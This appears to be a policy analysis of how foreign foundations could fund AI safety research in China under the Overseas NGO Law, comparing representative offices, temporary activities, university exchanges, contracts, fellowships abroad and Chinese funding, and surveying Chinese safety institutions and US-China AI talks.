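The German Marshall Fund argues that China is hurting itself by treating so many foreign groups as a threat. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to expand educational, cultural and business exchanges, but left out civil society organizations. Chinese NGOs have lost money and expertise because of the law. A worker at an environmental group in Guangzhou expected its income to fall by 10% in 2017. The police ministry has confiscated grants from foreign organizations with no activities in China, although a Chinese conservation foundation argues that the law doesn't cover such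 grants.

Foreign funders also face delays. Registering an office usually takes six to twelve months instead of the intended 60 days. Even at Give2Asia, an American charity with a registered office, each grant takes three or four months to approve. China wants its own NGOs to work abroad, and they need foreign partners to do so.

This argument is stronger for health and environmental charities than for arms control, because security researchers collect information about weapons and official thinking as part of their job, while a foreign clinic has no need to know about missile deployments. The official worry therefore has some basis, even if it is far too broad. But China also has an interest in foreign governments understanding its policies correctly, which is more likely if their experts can talk to Chinese ones.

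The German Marshall Fund doubts that China will relax the law itself and proposes smaller changes. Beijing could give clearer guidance to local governments, which are reluctant to support grant proposals for fear of reprisals, and could reward supervisory units for sponsoring foreign organizations.

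## Ways of funding AI safety work in China under these rules

Chinese institutions already pay for most AI safety research in China, much as they paid for most of the country's security experts before 2017. Foreign money could therefore do the most for independent groups and for young researchers who can't find a job in the field.

### Who pays now

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety and governance organization, publishes a regular survey of Chinese research. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives figures from the July 2026 edition. Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced models, in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten. These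 figures don't include the cost of the research or the number of people who worked on it full time.

The largest institutions involved are all state bodies or state-backed, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Corvino, who used to live in Beijing. He names Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, TC260 (a committee that writes technical standards) and a think tank under the industry ministry. None of them works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme, but it also builds its own models, so its safety researchers compete for money with colleagues trying to make AI more capable.

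Companies also pay for some research, though work they label "safety" may not be aimed at making AI less dangerous. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a department for AI data and safety in 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards, and evaluating quality. ByteDance would need to do much of this even if it weren't worried about dangerous AI.

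The same is true of a fund run by the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and Ant Group, a payments company. It offers 300,000 yuan (a little over $40,000) per project for one year, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026). One of its 26 topics is evaluating how controllable AI agents are, and another is hallucinations. Most of the rest are about improving products, for example by converting speech into singing or automating advertising bids. Applicants must be full-time academics, and postdoctoral researchers are not eligible, so the fund can't help recent graduates get started in AI safety.

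Companies also pay for safety services. They must get on a government list before they launch an AI product to the public, and vendors offer to handle the filing. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that over 6,000 companies have been approved. These customers have a reason to pay for whatever the regulator asks for, but little reason to fund research on risks it hasn't yet noticed.

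Charitable giving probably doesn't fill that gap. Chinese social organizations and Red Cross bodies received about 151 billion yuan in 2023, and companies gave 77% of it. Scientific research got less than 10%, and nobody has worked out how much of that went to AI safety. Corvino says that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", while he estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year. EconoTimes points out that his claim about China is an impression rather than a measurement. But he met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time and found almost no positions, a problem a fellowship could help with.

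### The association and Concordia AI

The China AI Safety and Development Association looks like the obvious partner for a foreign funder. It began in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris, and calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not seem set up to test models itself.

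The association had no dedicated staff or budget in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and Corvino still described it in October 2026 as a network of people employed elsewhere. A foundation that wanted to support it would presumably have to pay one of its members, most likely Tsinghua, which provides the association's address and telephone number. An official of China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs the association, but nobody has said what the backing consists of.

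Concordia is a separate organization with its own staff. It worked with Shanghai AI Lab on a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, and it holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Concordia has also published scores for how dangerous 47 models are, in Chinese and English, without apparent trouble from the authorities. On average the Chinese models do worse than the American ones, mainly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do so well. A Beijing organization can evidently publish unflattering technical results about Chinese companies, though not necessarily about the Chinese government.

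Concordia's legal form and funding sources are less clear. It is usually called a social enterprise, which describes its purpose but is not a legal form in China. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) calls it independent but does not discuss its income. Corvino describes China's independent safety organizations as thinly staffed or "financially opaque". Concordia's legal form matters to a foundation because companies cannot be partner units for temporary activities under the Overseas NGO Law. If Concordia is a company, it could sell a report to a foreign business, but it could not make the filing for a foundation's fellowship.

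Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered AI safety funding on 15 October 2026, ten days after Corvino's essay, so people in Beijing are at least discussing the shortage of money.

### A foundation with $200,000

Suppose an American foundation wants to pay for ten one-year fellowships, at $20,000 each, for doctoral students at a Chinese university to study how to detect deception in AI models and publish their results. The $200,000 budget is realistic. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call from the American funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, offers $200,000 to $2 million a year for work on AI governance. The fellowship budget is also nearly five times the size of a grant from the Ant Group fund.

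The foundation has six options, though one of them may not be lawful for it.

| Route | Who has to agree | Who decides what the fellows study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representative office | A supervisory unit and the police, with a new plan every year | The foundation, within the approved plan |
| Temporary activity | The university and any body whose approval it needs; the police receive a filing | Mostly the university |
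| Exchange between universities | Both universities, and possibly the police | The two universities |
| Contract for services | The seller, and probably the police if the buyer is a foundation | The buyer |
| Fellowships or meetings outside China | The fellows' universities or employers, and travel authorities for some people | The foundation and the foreign host |
| Chinese funding | The Chinese funder and the university | The Chinese funder and the university |

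#### Opening an office or filing a temporary activity

An office makes little sense for one fellowship, because setting it up and running it might use a large part of the $200,000 before any student received a stipend. The students would be fairly safe, since the police would have approved the office and seen its plans. Ford shows that a foundation can make grants this way, but no AI safety funder is known to have an office in mainland China. An office makes more sense for a foundation that expects to spend several million dollars over ten years. It could try Lin-gang, where the local authorities have offered to supervise technology organizations themselves.

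A temporary activity suits the example much better. The university would file with the police, receive the money in its own account and pay the students. The one-year limit matches the length of the fellowship, but a second group of students would need a second filing. The foundation could write selection criteria into its agreement with the university. But the university answers to the police for the project, so it would probably want to make the final decisions on topics and visiting lecturers.

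The main remaining risk to a student is a progress report that reveals unpublished test results or technical details of an unreleased Chinese model. The foundation can reduce this risk by asking only for published papers and a statement of how the university spent the money.

No AI safety fellowship is known to be among the temporary activities filed so far, though one could easily go unnoticed under a title like "graduate training in trustworthy AI".

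#### Going through another university or a contract

The foundation could instead give the $200,000 to an American university that runs a joint programme with the Chinese one. Academics on both sides would then choose the fellows and the topics, which may be better for the research and would make the foundation less visible. But the legal position is worse, because the police might not accept that the exception for academic cooperation covers a foundation's money. The police could also act against the Chinese university and its staff more easily than against the foundation. A cautious version would use American money only for the students' time at the American campus, and the Chinese university would pay their costs in China.

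American and British rules may also get in the way. 80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance* says the United States has increased its scrutiny of Chinese researchers' backgrounds and Britain vets Chinese postgraduates in AI. No American foundation is known to have paid for a safety fellowship through a university exchange. Chinese money could also go to researchers at American-linked institutions. NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university, advertised the Ant Group fund to its researchers.

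A contract for services is simpler for a company than for a foundation, because the Overseas NGO Law does not cover companies. An American AI developer could hire a Chinese firm to test its model for weaknesses in Mandarin. A foundation probably couldn't avoid the law by calling its payment a fee.

A contract is also a poor fit for a fellowship, because the university would have to promise a report or a dataset in return, and the foundation would specify what went into it. That gives the funder more control than any other arrangement inside China, but makes the work look more like gathering information at a foreigner's request, which is what the experts who consulted for Capvision were accused of. This is probably the most dangerous of the six options for the recipient. There seems to be no public case of a foundation using a contract to fund AI safety work.

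#### Paying for fellowships or meetings outside China

The Overseas NGO Law applies to activities in mainland China, so a fellowship in Singapore should not need a police filing if the money also stays abroad. The foundation and its host could choose the curriculum and invite whom they liked. The students would still need their university's permission to go, and the authorities restrict travel by some of China's leading AI staff. Students who returned to China would also remain subject to its espionage law.

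The same money would pay for fewer people. The AI Governance Exchange, a small group that wants to connect Chinese and Western AI safety work, budgeted $4,000 for a month of full-time work by one person in Singapore, according to its page on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. At that rate, $200,000 would support four fellows for a year and leave $8,000 for travel and everything else. But the foundation would not have to work out who may receive its money in China.

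The group's founders, a former policy researcher at ByteDance in Beijing and a former machine-learning engineer, explain on the same page why they chose Singapore. They write that the Chinese government tightly controls non-profits, and that a base in Singapore lets them do things Chinese organizations would find too sensitive. They also decided against having an American charity receive donations for them, because that would have made them a US-based organization and they wanted to be neutral. They put the cost of setting up at about $5,000, including $1,500 for a local director. At the time they were living on savings. Their page is a fundraising appeal, so it presents Singapore's advantages, but the reasons are specific and consistent with the law.

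Timing also mattered because a big machine-learning conference was coming to Singapore in April 2025, and the founders expected to meet Chinese and American researchers who couldn't easily visit each other's countries. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, also discusses Singapore's role as a bridge, so the idea isn't limited to people who have moved there.

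Meetings abroad have a longer record than fellowships. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva. A private mediation organization, the Shaikh Group, convened the meetings, according to *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety*, TodayHeadline's republication of a Financial Times report. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings, and this probably protected the Chinese participants better than secrecy would have.

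The clearest example of philanthropic funding is the two grants, totalling $1,167,513, that Open Philanthropy recommended to the Safe AI Forum for its work on AI policy. The forum brings Chinese and Western AI scientists together. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* copies the funder's data and lists $580,000 of general support for 2024, which may be one of the two grants. The grants don't show that any money reached a Chinese institution.

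#### Leaving the cost to Chinese funders

The foundation could also keep its $200,000 and offer the university a syllabus, reading lists and advice from researchers abroad. If the university wanted the programme, it could pay the students itself. This is the safest arrangement for the students, because no foreign organization is paying them, but it gives the foundation the least control. A Chinese funder might keep the programme's title but replace research on deception with work on filtering politically unwelcome answers, which Chinese regulators also count as safety.

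The university might still need to file a temporary activity if the foundation sent someone to teach.

Chinese institutions have already paid for work that a foreign safety funder would like. Shanghai AI Lab's risk evaluations, published in 2025, used software from Britain's AI safety institute. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluators now study similar risks in similar ways. Contributing the software cost Britain little compared with ten fellowships, and it shaped what a major Chinese laboratory measured.

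### Investments, and American objections to grants

Some Chinese safety groups are businesses, so a foreign supporter might consider buying shares in one. China controls investment differently from charity, and it has become stricter about investment. In spring 2026 Beijing blocked a $2 billion deal between Meta and Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, according to a New York Times article summarized in China AI News Digest (2026). That is a bad sign for anyone who hoped to fund safety work by investing in a Chinese start-up. But a foundation can't infer from it whether Beijing would accept a grant. An investor acquires part of a company and often a say in how it is run, while a grant for a fellowship transfers no ownership.

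A grant can also meet opposition in the funder's home country. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, treats China's advanced AI as a threat to American national security. A safety grant can also free up a laboratory's own money for capabilities. The US government added the Beijing Academy to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in March 2025, and several Chinese AI companies are also under trade restrictions. Paying students to publish safety research is easier to defend than paying a laboratory's general costs, but a foundation would still need legal advice before supporting a student at a listed institution.

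### How far the Russian experience applies

Russia's foreign-funded nuclear experts were vulnerable because they depended on grants that the state could make shameful, and because the state could change the rules after the money had arrived.

The comparison is weakest on dependence on foreign money. If every foreign grant for Chinese AI safety stopped, the 20 university groups would still have their salaries and Shanghai AI Lab would still have its safety programme. Chinese charities more widely have also shifted to domestic money. Corvino cites Shawn Shieh, a researcher on Chinese civil society, who found that many non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money abroad to getting 80–90% of it in China in the years after the Overseas NGO Law.

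A $200,000 grant might pay most of the staff of a small independent group with almost no Chinese income, and losing the grant might close the group. A foundation that seeks out the most independent people in Chinese AI safety and supports them generously could recreate the Russian problem on a small scale. Ten fellowships at a large university would not do that, though a fellow might still have nowhere to work afterwards.

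The risk of stigma is real. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on American laboratories to slow down, and also proposed keeping advanced chips from China. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) quoted Chinese observers who called the debate a "silent AI Cold War" meant to contain China. It also listed Anthropic's contracts and other ties with American national-security agencies. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose institute had taken part in unofficial talks with Americans, said in a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) that she wanted to manage the risks together with the United States. She was disappointed that Amodei's essay suggested less room for cooperation than she had expected.

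This could become a bigger problem for grants. Corvino predicts that Western AI safety philanthropy will pass $1 billion a year by 2027, as OpenAI and Anthropic go public and make some of their staff rich. If he is right, more of the money offered to Chinese researchers will come from the companies that Chinese state media accuse of trying to hold China back. The risk to grants is an inference, since no Chinese official is known to have objected to a safety grant on these grounds. Still, a Chinese professor would be wise to ask where a foundation's money came from.

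Beijing has also changed its position on AI talks before. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* quotes someone who worked on the issue as saying that Beijing first gave the Biden administration "essentially a cold shoulder". Chinese officials disliked American export controls and didn't want to discuss safety during a technology race. They later agreed to talk, partly because other countries expected the United States and China to take the lead. A dispute over chips could lead them to refuse again.

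#### Official interest in AI safety

However, Chinese leaders are now clearly interested in AI safety. President Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026. According to the titles of Concordia AI's briefs that September, China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control over AI and about the use of AI in biology, and TC260 had issued a third version of its safety framework. The head of Shanghai AI Lab chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he used the group's first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for more international cooperation. One of his four deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which also oversees foreign NGOs.

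The police ministry's involvement may help a funder a little, since it would be odd for the police to treat AI safety as a foreign idea while helping to write the standards for it. But the ministry's interest in the subject doesn't automatically extend to foreign money. MacArthur left Moscow despite its partnership with Russia's education ministry. Corvino thinks Beijing would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for AI safety. That seems right, because a government that considers a field important has more reason to fund and control it itself.

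#### The government talks

The US and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI, which looked likely to end a two-year freeze, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. No formal talks had followed by mid-September. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought anything like an arms-control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

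Even modest talks make experts who understand American safety research useful to Chinese officials, which makes it safer for those experts to meet foreigners. In Russia, the decline in official nuclear cooperation made such meetings riskier for experts. China's experts could lose their protection if the talks failed.

Foreign-funding rules alone are unlikely to severely weaken Chinese AI safety research, because the government is interested in it and it has domestic funding. But independent groups that depend on foreign grants are much less protected, and they may be the groups a foreign foundation most wants to support.

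### Inside China, outside it, or without money

It is hard to find anyone who publicly argues for large foreign grants inside China. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call has no geographic restrictions, though charities outside the United States may need extra checks. This suggests that Coefficient Giving would consider a Chinese applicant, but not that it has approved one or wants to. Corvino makes the best case that money would help, since he thinks the main obstacle for Chinese AI safety is material rather than ideological. But he also expects the state to limit foreign funding. Small grants that a university files openly would be consistent with both views, though he doesn't explicitly propose them.

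The AI Governance Exchange prefers to work outside China. Its founders' argument is strongest for dialogue and for research that a Chinese university would refuse to host. But a programme in Singapore reaches only people who can leave China, and they must be able to find work when they return. A funder may also underestimate the risk of working abroad. If a project is too sensitive for an organization in Beijing, a Chinese researcher who flies to Singapore for it may have to explain the trip afterwards.

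Others propose exchange without mentioning funding. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the dialogue with helping to prepare the two governments' meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It calls for more shared practices for controlling AI but does not ask for grants to Chinese institutions. This omission suggests that MacCarthy and Schonander would prefer exchange to grants, though they do not say so. The same is true of Xiao Qian, who asked for cooperation and did not mention funding.

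Exchange also goes in the other direction. In October 2026, Concordia staff visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to explain China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico report cited in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). American researchers wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Concordia also held meetings in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

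This approach has the best record. It has continued through export controls, a pandemic and a change of American president, and Chinese participants can truthfully say that no foreign foundation pays their salaries. However, most of the people it reaches already have good jobs at Tsinghua, Concordia or similar institutions. It does very little for a graduate in Beijing who wants to work on AI safety but can't find funding.

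Funders also have to consider how their mistakes could affect other funders. 80,000 Hours warns that one person acting alone can do widespread damage in this field, and advises consulting people who know it well. A foundation that mishandled a filing might lose only its $200,000, but the university could then refuse the next foreign proposal on AI safety, even if a different funder had prepared it carefully.
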